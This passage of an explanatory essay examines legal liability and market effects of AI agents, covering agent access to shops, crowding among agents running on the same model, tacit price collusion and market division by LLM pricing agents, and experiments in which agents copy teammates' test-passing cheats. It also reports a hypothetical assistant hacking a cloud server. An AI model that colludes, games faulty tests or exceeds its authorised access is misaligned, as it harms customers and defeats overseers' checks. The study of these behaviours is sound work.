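Treating an agent as its user's tool is least convincing when the user never asked for the visit. IMDA's group discussed a hypothetical case in which Alice's assistant hacks into a cloud company's servers to fetch her card details while she is asleep. The CFAA, the main law against hacking, punishes only intentional access. Alice did not intend the hack, her assistant is not a person, and the assistant's provider could argue that it had no such intent either. It could turn out that nobody violated the CFAA, and the cloud company would then have to rely on claims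 such as negligence.

John Hinderaker, another of the appeal judges, asked a related question at the June hearing: "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The judges did not have to answer it in their ruling, because Comet's users had asked the Assistant to shop on Amazon. Cooley notes that the judges did not rule out a different result if an agent has more autonomy or its provider exercises more control.

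The ruling also exposes users, because if the customer is the one who enters Amazon's computers, Amazon's remaining claims may be stronger against her than against Perplexity. Goldman worries that people could accidentally incur serious legal liability unless they checked every website's rules before visiting it with an agent. But he also notes that Amazon clearly stated its wishes, and that website owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors.

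### Duties to admit outsiders under EU law

American competition law rarely requires a company to deal with its rivals. EU law goes further, but it does not give customers a general right to use agents on a shop's website. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU database law did not prevent an airline from using its website's terms to restrict what a price-comparison company did with its fares. A European shop could try to restrict agents in the same way.

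The Digital Markets Act places extra duties on very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", including Amazon's marketplace. Under article 6(9), Amazon must give a customer, or a third party she authorises, free and continuous access to data she has provided or generated there. An agent could use this access to learn which paper she bought last year, but the article does not give it a right to order more.

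Article 6(7) of the same law requires gatekeepers to let outside developers use the same operating system and virtual assistant features that the gatekeepers' own services use. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google should do this for rival AI services on Android phones. This could help an outside agent work as well as Gemini on a phone, but it wouldn't give the agent access to online shops.

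Competition law might do more to help agents get access. Google refused to let an app for finding charging stations run on Android Auto, its software for car screens. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that such a refusal can be an abuse of a dominant position if the company designed its platform for others to use, even if the app could survive without it. The company can justify a refusal by showing that admitting the app would endanger the platform's security. An AI company could argue that Amazon's store is also an open platform, but Amazon opened it to sellers, not to buyers' agents. The Commission's interim order on WhatsApp is also a limited precedent, because it restored access that Meta had allowed before.

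Banking offers a closer model. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018, a bank must let a licensed company start payments from a customer's account if she explicitly consents. The company doesn't need a contract with the bank, but it must identify itself each time and carry insurance or a similar guarantee. The bank can refuse if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, and must report the refusal to its regulator. If an unauthorised payment goes through, the bank refunds the customer first and can recover the money from the company if the company was at fault.

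A similar rule for large marketplaces would address the main complaint on each side. The Assistant would have to identify itself as an agent, and Amazon could no longer block it just for being one. Customers would know whom to approach about an order they had not authorised. They would still have no remedy for the order of 40 packs of paper if it legally counted as authorised, so the rule would need a separate provision for agents' mistakes. It would also need a regulator to license agents, and the cost of a licence and insurance could keep out the small developers that open access is supposed to help.

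## Whether markets of similar agents coordinate or fail together

If a law required large marketplaces to admit outside agents, many more agents would compete for the same hotel rooms, delivery slots and concert tickets. They could fail to coordinate, as when every assistant in town reserves a table at every restaurant. Hadfield and Koh ask whether such congestion could erase what people gain from easier searching.

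One view is that agents will share scarce resources better than people do, because they can respond to prices instantly and negotiate deals that no person would have time for. The opposing view is that agents will crowd into one option unless someone designs the market to prevent it, because most of them run on a few models and tend to make the same choice when they have the same information.

### Bargaining over roads, clean air and hotel rooms

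Krier makes the most ambitious case for bargaining in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from externalities, the effects that people's actions have on others who had no say in them. When a diesel van drives down a street where a child has asthma, the fumes harm the child, and the driver doesn't compensate the family. Ronald Coase argued that people could settle such conflicts privately if bargaining took little money or effort. In practice nobody negotiates with every passing van, so a council bans some traffic instead, regardless of how urgent each trip is.

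In Krier's scheme, the family's agent would announce a price for driving a diesel vehicle down the street. The van's agent would compare this with the cost of a detour, then pay or go another way. If a neighbour in labour needed to get to the hospital, the residents' agents would drop their prices to clear the road for her. No official would need to know how much each household values clean air, because the prices would show it.

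Agents could bargain over hotel rooms in the same way. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two agents that want the same holiday accommodation, one of which gives way in return for a payment. Suppose one family has booked the last room by the beach, which it values at $40 more than its second choice, and another family values the room at $90 more than its own second choice. If the first family gives up the room for $60, it gains $20 and the other family gains $30. Agents could arrange this trade for families who have never met and would not arrange it themselves.

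Even when negotiating takes little time or money, one person can block a deal that would benefit everyone. For example, a developer might be willing to pay up to $2 million to build beside 100 homes whose owners would each accept $15,000, or $1.5 million in total. If one owner holds out for $600,000, the total rises to almost $2.1 million and the deal fails.

Krier suggests that the owners form a club. Each privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software turns these figures into a single offer to the developer. He argues that owners would not gain by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price and a high figure could prevent the deal. This argument holds only if no single figure sets the price. If every owner has to agree, the common price must satisfy the most demanding of them, so she still has a reason to exaggerate. Krier would also tax people on the values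 they claim, which would make inflated claims expensive.

All of this assumes that agents respond sensibly when their choices turn out badly. But in one recent experiment, most agents choosing a commuter's daily route stayed on a slow road even though the other road was almost empty.

### Fifty agents and two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose between two identical roads to work each day. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. If n agents chose a road, the trip on it took 20 + 80n/50 minutes. The trip therefore took 60 minutes when the agents split evenly and 100 minutes when they all chose the same road.

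If a share p of the drivers takes one road, the average trip lasts p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) minutes, which simplifies to 60 + 160(p − ½)². Because the deviation from an even split is squared, small imbalances add little time. A split of 30 to 20 adds only 1.6 minutes to the average, but a split of 47 to 3 adds 31.

Every agent knew the rules, as well as its own road and travel time on each of the previous five days. The researchers varied the message that all the agents received each morning. The table gives the median travel time from ten 60-day runs with each message.

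| Morning message | Average trip | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all of them changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes | About two thirds changed roads each day |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | They stayed close to an even split |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers were expected to follow it | 95 minutes | About 96 per cent used the same road |

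Without a message, agents on the slow road all moved to the fast one, which made it the slow road the next day. When a message recommended a road and included the warning, agents expected others to follow the recommendation, so they avoided that road and it stayed almost empty. The next morning's message recommended the same road again, with the same warning.

At a split of 47 to 3, a driver on the crowded road needs 95.2 minutes. A driver who switched alone would be one of four on the other road and would need 26.4 minutes. Hardly any agents switched, and none of the ten groups escaped the pattern when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days. In smaller groups, an agent that did reach the empty road usually went back to the crowded one the next day.

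Almost every agent could have saved more than an hour by changing its own choice. In an ordinary traffic jam, by contrast, each driver may be doing the best they can given what everyone else does, which is called a Nash equilibrium. The agents failed together because they shared the same faulty response.

The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning also pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash away from the recommended road, but added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their average trips. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini's trips averaged about 92 minutes without reasoning, but 70 at low reasoning effort and 75 at medium. However, the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even when it received only the tip, without the warning, and its trips averaged 92 minutes. It mentioned other drivers' reactions in its explanations even more often than GPT-5.4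 mini did. More reasoning therefore doesn't reliably prevent crowding, since it can lead to more second-guessing.

The prompts may have encouraged this, because they all told agents to consider how others might react. Real drivers' agents would also have more than two routes to choose from. But the experiment shows that testing one agent at a time would miss the problem, because avoiding a road that others may crowd looks reasonable when one agent does it and becomes a problem when 46 copies do the same.

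### People took the road that agents avoided

The researchers also recruited 240 people to play in 12 groups of 20, with a bonus for short trips. Half the groups saw the previous day's travel times and half saw the tip with the warning. Both halves averaged about 62 minutes, the same as 20 drivers choosing by coin flip. People stayed near an even split, although few of them behaved like the average. Some consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it. Of the 120 people who saw the warning, 11 followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days, compared with 98 of 100 agents in groups of the same size.

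Another 240 people then shared the roads with agents, and everyone received the tip and the warning.

| Agents among the 20 drivers | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

In groups with 15 agents, people chose the recommended road 91 per cent of the time. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, so the people came close to the best result that the agents' behaviour allowed. They did not know how many agents they faced. When asked, people estimated the agents' share at 63 to 69 per cent on average, whether it was really 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

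With ten agents, the group's average was almost as good as that of a group made up only of people, but the agents' trips took nine minutes longer than the people's. If these had been real commutes, people who delegated would have lost time to the benefit of those who decided for themselves. Ezaki and colleagues caution that they measured times in a game and did not test whether real clients would lose in this way.

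Such losses are hard to handle under the rules on responsibility. Each agent stayed within its mandate and no single choice caused the crowding, so a commuter who sued would struggle to show which mistake had delayed her. Her agent's provider might be the only party able to see the pattern, which is a reason to expect providers to test their agents in groups, even if courts never make them pay for an individual delay.

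### Why copies of a model struggle to differ

Researchers call it monoculture when agents make similar choices. This can be useful, for example when two people who have lost each other in Paris both go to the Eiffel Tower. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares how well language models and people can match one another's choices and how well they can avoid matching them.

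In one study, 16 models and 301 people answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others had to give the same answer as an unseen partner, or a different one. People earned a reward for succeeding, while the models received only the instruction and no money. The table shows how often two answers matched.

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
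|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models understood the task. Their matching rate rose when they had to agree and fell when they had to differ, and they often identified the right strategy in their written reasoning, such as choosing something obscure. But copies of a model often chose the same obscure answer. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy reduced the matching rate by only two percentage points. Results varied widely among the models. When they were supposed to differ, copies of Gemma 3 27B, a small Google model, matched 93 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for copies of DeepSeek-R1.

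A worked example in the same paper shows how this can do harm in a labour market. Two firms each use an agent to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. An agent can read CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73 per cent of each firm's new staff are highly productive. If both read the same documents, the share falls to 69 per cent because both firms misjudge the same people, even though each agent is as accurate as before.

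Monoculture may matter less when agents have different roles. A 2025 bargaining study by Imas and others, cited by Ballestero and colleagues, found no evidence that deals made through AI were more alike than deals between people. A buyer and a seller want opposite things, so they have little reason to choose alike, whereas commuters, ticket buyers and recruiters compete with others in the same position.

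### When crowding wastes capacity

Crowding does no harm if the popular option has room for everyone. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes simulated markets for expert services, such as car repairs, where customers can't judge what they need. In every condition, AI buyers sent a much larger share of their business to a single seller than people do. Competition usually pushed prices to between 2.7 and 4.7 units, compared with 5.2 to 5.8 in an experiment with people, and AI buyers almost always did better than human buyers. The AI markets as a whole often did better than human markets, but under some rules their efficiency collapsed.

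The risk is greater when capacity is fixed. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one computing job each and a choice of two servers. The larger server had recovered from a failure, but an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable. Better information helped the agents discover the recovery. In one version with GPT-6 Luna, a 69-word explanation of how the server might recover cut missed deadlines from 61 to 7 per cent.

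The agents still had to divide the available capacity among themselves. In the final round of another test, nine jobs remained, and the recovered server could take six while the other could take two. After seeing a record that a job had just succeeded on the recovered server, agents running on four of the five models sent nearly every job there. They completed about six jobs and left the smaller server idle, although sending two jobs to it would have raised the total to eight. An agent that switched to the idle server would have been certain to succeed, compared with a two-in-three chance on the crowded one. Agents running on the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server too heavily and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

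The same unanimous choice wasted nothing when only six jobs remained, or when the agents could try again in another round. By this logic, agents that all prefer the same hotel chain do little harm in a quiet week, but agents that all try to buy the same 500 concert tickets could leave seats elsewhere unsold.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied four agents that each decided whether to request a resource that could serve two of them. If every agent flipped a coin, three or more would request the resource, and so overload it, 31.25 per cent of the time. Groups of small models overloaded it in 53.8 per cent of rounds and groups of larger models in 72.5 per cent. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in other ways, including the agents' assigned personalities, so the comparison does not establish that more capable models coordinate worse.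 Personality alone made a large difference. With three agents and room for one, a group told to be optimistic overloaded the resource in 89 per cent of rounds, and a group told to be cautious in 25 per cent.

### Evidence from financial markets

Programs have traded in financial markets for years, so these markets provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. In May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Many researchers attribute this "flash crash" to interactions among trading algorithms, and Tomašev and colleagues cite it as a warning for agent markets. They expect agents to negotiate increasingly fast on their users' behalf, so a similar failure could spread before anyone could intervene.

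The comparison is useful but limited, because the algorithms of 2010 were much simpler than today's agents and did not share a language model. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, described a closer parallel in 2023, when he warned that traders who rely on the same underlying model or data source might make similar decisions and leave markets more fragile. Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Cao and others that presents field evidence of such monoculture in the cryptocurrency market and attributes it to access to generative AI. This evidence supports the concern about similar behaviour but does not show that it will cause a crash, since traders who all hold their assets are also behaving alike.

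### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Several remedies are available, though researchers have tried only some of them on AI agents.

| Remedy | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | A hotel raises its rate as agents book rooms | Small simulations |
| Random choice | An agent draws lots between two equally good routes | Experiments with questions and simple games |
| Varied models | Commuters' agents run on models from different companies | Experiments with pairs of models, but not in a market |
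| Different information | A traffic service warns only some agents | Experiments with roads and servers |
| Limits on requests | An agent may hold one restaurant reservation at a time | Research on matching platforms |
| Limits on links to the wider economy | Agents trade in a separate currency | Proposals only |

#### Prices and exchanges

Agents may need people to set up a market before they can use prices. Imas and Krishnan gave each agent one good and a wish for another. The agents bartered easily in tiny groups, but fewer than half of the trades succeeded in groups of 8 to 12. An owner of apples who wants a chicken must find someone who has a chicken and wants apples, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size. A central planner helped only slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs did not help much either, and the agents discussed using them as money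 but never did. When the researchers introduced money and an exchange, every agent got what it wanted.

This is good evidence that a suitable institution can matter more than a capable negotiator. But the exchange worked perfectly and its prices stayed fixed, so the experiment does not show how agents would cope with shortages or sudden price changes.

In *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay on Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan and Imas then applied the idea to matching people, for instance on dating apps. The title alludes to a shared pasture that herders ruin because each gains by adding another cow. They argue that an agent can find better matches by learning what its user wants, but that markets become necessary once everyone has an agent. According to the economics blog Knowledge Problem, congestion from universal adoption in their simulation reduced people's welfare by 88 per cent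 until the researchers introduced prices.

Simple auctions may also work reasonably well. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) examines a market in which agents bid for the right to answer a user's request. The winner pays its own bid, so agents bid less than the job is worth to them. If an agent that values the job at $10 bids $6 and another that values it at $8 bids $7, the second agent wins and $2 of value is lost. In theory such losses can be large, but in the paper's simulations they were often much smaller than the worst case.

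Prices help only if agents respond to them. In the road game, most agents ignored a strong incentive, a saving of 69 minutes. A toll might work better because a driver knows it before she chooses a road, whereas her travel time depends on what others do. The toll would have to rise as drivers booked, since one that changed only the next day might send the whole crowd to the other road. The researchers did not test tolls.

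Prices also favour people with more money. Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency. They aim for an outcome in which no user would prefer another's purchases and remaining currency to their own. They acknowledge that a more capable agent might still bid better, and that people without agents would need some other way to take part.

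#### Random choice and varied models

If the drivers in the road game had flipped coins, their trips would have averaged 60.8 minutes, less than with any of the four messages. Coin flips would be easy to arrange, but language models are bad at choosing randomly. Ballestero and colleagues asked models to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random. Copies of the same model then gave matching answers 12 per cent of the time, down from 26 per cent when they simply tried to differ. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's text more random, also reduced matches, but the models still did worse than people. It would be safer to have ordinary code make the random choice.

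Flipping a coin works well when agents choose between two equal roads, but when the options are unequal, someone has to know their capacities to set the odds. For the nine jobs on unequal servers, each agent should have chosen the larger server about 74 per cent of the time, which would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. Random choice is also harmful when agents need to make the same choice, such as where to meet.

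Using different models reduced unwanted matches from 27 to 8 per cent. Giving copies of the same model different personalities also brought them closer to people, though they still matched more often than people did. No one has tested whether a mixture of models would have kept the two roads balanced. A commuter can choose only her own agent, so if most others choose the same popular one, her choice does little to relieve the crowding.

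#### Different information for different agents

In road games with 20 agents, the researchers gave some agents the warning and the rest yesterday's travel times. Trips averaged 71 minutes when no agents received the warning, 65 when five did, 80 when 15 did and 95 when all 20 did. About 70 per cent of the agents that saw travel times chose the previously less crowded road, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw the warning. Warning roughly three agents in ten therefore brings the share of all agents choosing that road close to half.

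In the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a private random number without saying how to use it. The number of jobs completed rose from 6.0 to 7.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 4.9 to 7.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. To check that the numbers helped because they differed, they also gave all nine agents in a group the same number. Sol's result fell to 5.1, because whole groups reacted to the number in the same way.

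Private numbers did not work for every model. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna still sent almost every job to the same server, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a third of the time. Giving each agent a strict rule for which server to use for which numbers worked well with Sol and Haiku, which completed about 7.5 jobs. Ezaki and colleagues also suggest a coordinator that assigns jobs one by one, but have not tested it.

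A traffic service that deliberately gave different customers different information would have to explain why. A driver might accept a random number that sends her down one road, but object if the service withheld a warning it gave her neighbour. Random numbers, or an open rule for using them, therefore seem easier to defend than selective warnings.

#### Limits on requests

A market can also limit how many requests each agent makes. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), which simulates AI agents choosing freight carriers, cites earlier research on matching platforms in which limiting or redirecting applications restored the welfare lost to congestion. The paper's own remedy is to tell the agents about carriers' capacity. The server experiment suggests that information alone may not be enough, because agents that all learn of the same free capacity may all rush to use it.

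### Keeping a failure inside the agent market

Other proposals accept that some agent markets will fail and try to stop the damage from spreading. *Virtual Agent Economies* uses the term "permeability" for how easily events in an agent market affect the wider economy, and vice versa. Today's agents spend ordinary money in ordinary shops, so permeability is high. If agents instead traded with one another in a separate currency that people could exchange for ordinary money only under certain rules, a sudden collapse in prices in the agent market would do less damage to the wider economy.

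In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose further barriers. Their main concern is that many limited agents might together become as capable as a human across all kinds of tasks, but several of the measures would also address crowding. An agent market would have monitored entry and exit points, and a person would approve important actions before they took effect. If agents suddenly began to trade much faster, automatic circuit breakers would slow them down or pause the market. A tiny tax on every interaction would discourage agents from sending thousands of needless requests. At ten cents a booking, an assistant that reserved 200 restaurant tables would cost its user $20 in tax.

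The paper acknowledges a conflict between safety and usefulness, which it calls the leakage problem. Agents are valuable because they can affect the real world, but any channel they use to do so can also carry a failure. An agent can't book a holiday, for example, without access to a real airline. Human approval would also be hard to maintain if agents made more requests than people could read. A pause could also do harm if it came after a family's agent had bought flights but before it had found a hotel. Nobody has yet tried these barriers in a working agent market.

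Who could introduce these remedies depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. A company that runs all the agents in a system can change them itself. Organisations that share a marketplace can agree on common rules, though their interests may conflict. On the open internet nobody is in charge, failures can involve whole populations of agents, and remedies depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

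A company with a fleet of delivery agents could therefore have them choose between routes at random now. A booking platform could limit each user to one table a night. But a restaurant that takes bookings through its own website can't see what an agent has reserved elsewhere, so the restaurants in a town would have to agree to share their bookings before they could enforce the same limit.

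## Who answers when agents raise prices or cheat together

In the road game, agents that crowded onto one road mostly wasted their own users' time. Sellers' agents, however, can collude without being told to, which benefits their users at customers' expense. Agents that work together can also copy forbidden shortcuts from one another. An agent that does either may look harmless when tested alone.

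### When undercutting stops paying

Suppose four similar hotels in a resort each spend $100 a night to provide a room, and 100 people are considering a visit. The figures below are scaled up from a simulated market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026).

| Prices | Rooms sold per night | Profit per night |
|---|---|---|
| All four hotels charge $205 | 19 each | $2,000 each |
| One hotel charges $150 and the others $205 | 68 at the cheaper hotel, 7 at each of the others | $3,400 for the cheaper hotel, $800 for each of the others |
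| All four charge $133 | 25 each | $800 each |

A single owner of all four hotels would charge $205. The competitive price is $133, at which no hotel can gain by changing its price while the others keep theirs.

A hotel that cuts its price from $205 to $150 gains $1,400 on the first night. If the others respond the next day and all four end up at $133, it earns $1,200 a night less than if it had stayed at $205. After two nights at $133, it is worse off overall. If its rivals took a week to notice, it would gain $9,800 first, so the cut would be much more tempting. Programs that constantly check one another's prices remove this delay.

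The choice also depends on patience. Let δ be the value today of a dollar that the hotel will earn tomorrow. If the others would never return to $205 after a cut, staying at $205 pays when

2,000/(1 − δ) ≥ 3,400 + 800δ/(1 − δ),

which is true if δ is at least 0.54. Almost any hotel that plans to be open next month meets that condition. Economists call the result tacit collusion, because the hotels keep prices high without agreeing to.

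Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple programs can learn to collude on prices. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries many prices and keeps updating its estimate of how profitable each one is. The programs reached high prices without communicating, and responded to a price cut with several rounds of low prices before gradually raising them again to the old level. Other researchers have since shown that programs can get stuck at high prices because they experiment too little, so a high price does not always prove coordination. Q-learning also needs long training, and competitors can exploit it, which limits its appeal to real businesses.

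Some evidence comes from real markets. According to Lee, where two German petrol stations were local rivals, margins rose if both had adopted pricing software, but not if only one had.

### Language models as price setters

Language models can set prices without extra training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. Each agent received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit. It could not send messages, and its instructions did not mention that its rival was a program. The competitive price was 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92.

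The researchers compared two instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first added that it should not "undermine profitability", and the second added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level in both cases, but the first instruction led to higher prices and to profits close to the maximum. The second led to an average price of about 1.69. A shopkeeper could hardly have predicted this difference from the wording, particularly since agents with the first instruction also answered that lower prices sell more all 20 times the researchers asked.

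To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues replaced some agents' notes to themselves with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Concern about price wars explains part of the high prices. In theory, agents that care less about the future should collude less, but telling them to prefer earlier profits barely changed the average price. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with the first instruction and GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79, so the problem remained.

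Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested which conditions break collusion between AI agents, mostly using an open model from DeepSeek.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one told to seek immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to past prices | 7% |
| A language-model agent and a Q-learning program | 2–8% |
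| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

An agent that can't see a rival's price cut can't respond to it, which helps explain the third row. The last rows suggest that adding competitors eventually protects customers, but four sellers were not enough in Lee's experiment. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 per cent of the extra profit a cartel could make. The figure was 72 per cent for a small Gemini model and 24 per cent for a DeepSeek model. Copies of GPT-5 nano captured none, because they often drifted to prices so high that customers stayed away.

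Mixing models did not reliably keep profits down. Two Claude and two Gemini sellers captured 92 per cent of the extra profit, more than either model captured when selling alongside copies of itself, while four sellers, one from each company, captured 2 per cent. Lee ran the cheapest models with little or no reasoning, and the evidence on most individual mixtures is statistically weak. The ranking of models will probably change with the next releases.

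### Dividing a market

Agents can also avoid competing by each selling a different product. Lin and colleagues (2024) gave two agents the same two products to sell, and each agent could make one of them more cheaply than its rival. Each agent largely withdrew from the product its rival made more cheaply, leaving the rival with a near-monopoly.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 90 runs under each of three conditions. Some specialisation is normal when costs differ, so they counted only specialisation above the competitive level. They found severe market division in 50 per cent of runs without rules against it, and in 44 per cent when the agents' instructions included a written ban. In the third condition, a program monitored the market and could warn firms, fine them up to a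 full round's profit or suspend them. Severe division fell to 5.6 per cent of runs. This is strong evidence that penalties changed the agents' behaviour, but the program penalised some of the same patterns that the researchers measured. Firms might learn to divide a market in ways that the program doesn't detect.

A written ban on collusion worked much better in the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues than in the market-division experiment, where it made the same model's average behaviour more collusive. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents priced 57 per cent above the competitive level without the ban and 29 per cent below it when told to avoid collusion. There were only five pricing runs per condition, and the two markets worked differently, so a company should test a ban in a market like its own before relying on it. Few companies would choose an instruction that, like this one, pushes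 their prices down almost to cost.

### Why competition law may miss it

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law similarly prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", a broader term that covers firms knowingly cooperating instead of competing. Neither generally prevents a hotel from watching its rivals' prices and independently deciding to match them. A ban on that would be hard to obey, since a hotel can't sensibly set prices without considering its competitors. Four agents that watch one another's prices and never undercut them may be doing only this, in which case neither law would generally prohibit their conduct.

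The hotels' owners may not know. Fish and colleagues describe a well-meaning merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would lead her to collude. GPT-4 answered that it would not. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) suggests that regulators may need to examine agents' instructions and written reasoning as well as their code and prices. But if innocent-looking wording can raise prices, instructions alone would reveal little, and regulators would probably have to run the agents together.

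An agreement is easier to prove if the agents talk to each other. In an experiment by Andon Labs that Fish and colleagues cite, language models that could communicate did so to collude. Under contract law, two programs can already make a contract that nobody reviewed, so a court might also find an agreement in messages between two sellers' agents.

So far, American enforcers have had the most success against software that connects competitors through shared data. The Justice Department accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents, of using landlords' private data to help them avoid competing. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' current private data to set rents. Keppo and colleagues see their result on access to past prices as supporting this approach. The support is indirect, because in many markets anyone can see competitors' prices, and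 the settlement does not stop agents from responding to these public prices.

Using the same pricing software as a competitor is not in itself illegal. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled against hotel guests who complained that competing Las Vegas hotels had licensed the same pricing software. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with one another, and the court held that the licences themselves did not restrain trade. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 325, has prohibited using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and coercing others to adopt its prices. The law might not apply to four hotels whose agents only watch public prices.

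Enforcers have nevertheless warned companies not to blame their software. In 2025, a senior Justice Department official spoke of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". Fish and colleagues report that another official, Daniel Glad, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Ballestero and colleagues quote him as adding that companies should ask whether a tool helps them coordinate with competitors. Such warnings encourage companies to test their agents but do not change what a prosecutor has to prove.

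### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also copy each other's misconduct when no prices are involved. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, recording the design and predictions before the data came in. The agents wrote computer programs, which an automatic test checked. One part of the test was wrong, so only a program that broke the rules could pass. An honest agent could fail the test or report the fault.

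Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could read a record showing their teammates' work and whether the system had accepted it. After seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Even when the record was empty, 33 per cent of team agents cheated, mainly because their instructions said that the system accepted work that passed the visible tests.

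Catching a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them cheated too. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them a method that passes the test.

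Warnings worked best when they came early. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if it showed that the system had. Cheating could also carry over to a new task. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

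Vaid did not test agents with different owners. Rival companies rarely let each other read their agents' work, which removes the main channel in these experiments. But sellers' agents in an online marketplace can see one another's listings. If a hotel's invented reviews keep it at the top of the ranking, another hotel's agent can see the trick and the marketplace's apparent approval. One result suggests that copying doesn't depend on being teammates. Lone agents cheated in 12 of 60 cases after seeing a working cheat with no author named, compared with 4 of 60 when they saw no cheat. Attributing the cheat to a teammate whose work the system had accepted made no difference.

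Different owners may also choose different models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so no company's models reliably avoid copying. Cheating could plausibly spread between companies, but these experiments covered only programming tasks and do not establish how common it would be.

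### Whom to hold responsible

Suppose each of the four hotels tells its agent to maximise long-run profit. Each owner tests the agent in a simulation where competitors' prices stay fixed, and it chooses sensible prices. Once all four agents are running, they keep rooms at $205, which is $72 above the competitive price.

#### Each deployer for its own agent

The hotel chose the instruction, keeps the extra profit and can change its price at any time. If the hotel notices that its agent never undercuts the others and does nothing about it, holding the hotel responsible is fair. But in this case each owner can show that its agent passed a test and that its instruction was innocent. Even under strict liability, guests would have to show that the hotel did something wrong and what a competitive price would have been. Researchers know that price only because they wrote the rules of the market.

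Dividing the blame according to each agent's behaviour is also difficult. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini agents pulled prices up, but the DeepSeek agents charged slightly less than they did and earned more. Lee points out that a rule against leading prices up would catch the sellers that gained least. Targeting the sellers that gained most would mean penalising agents that had only followed.

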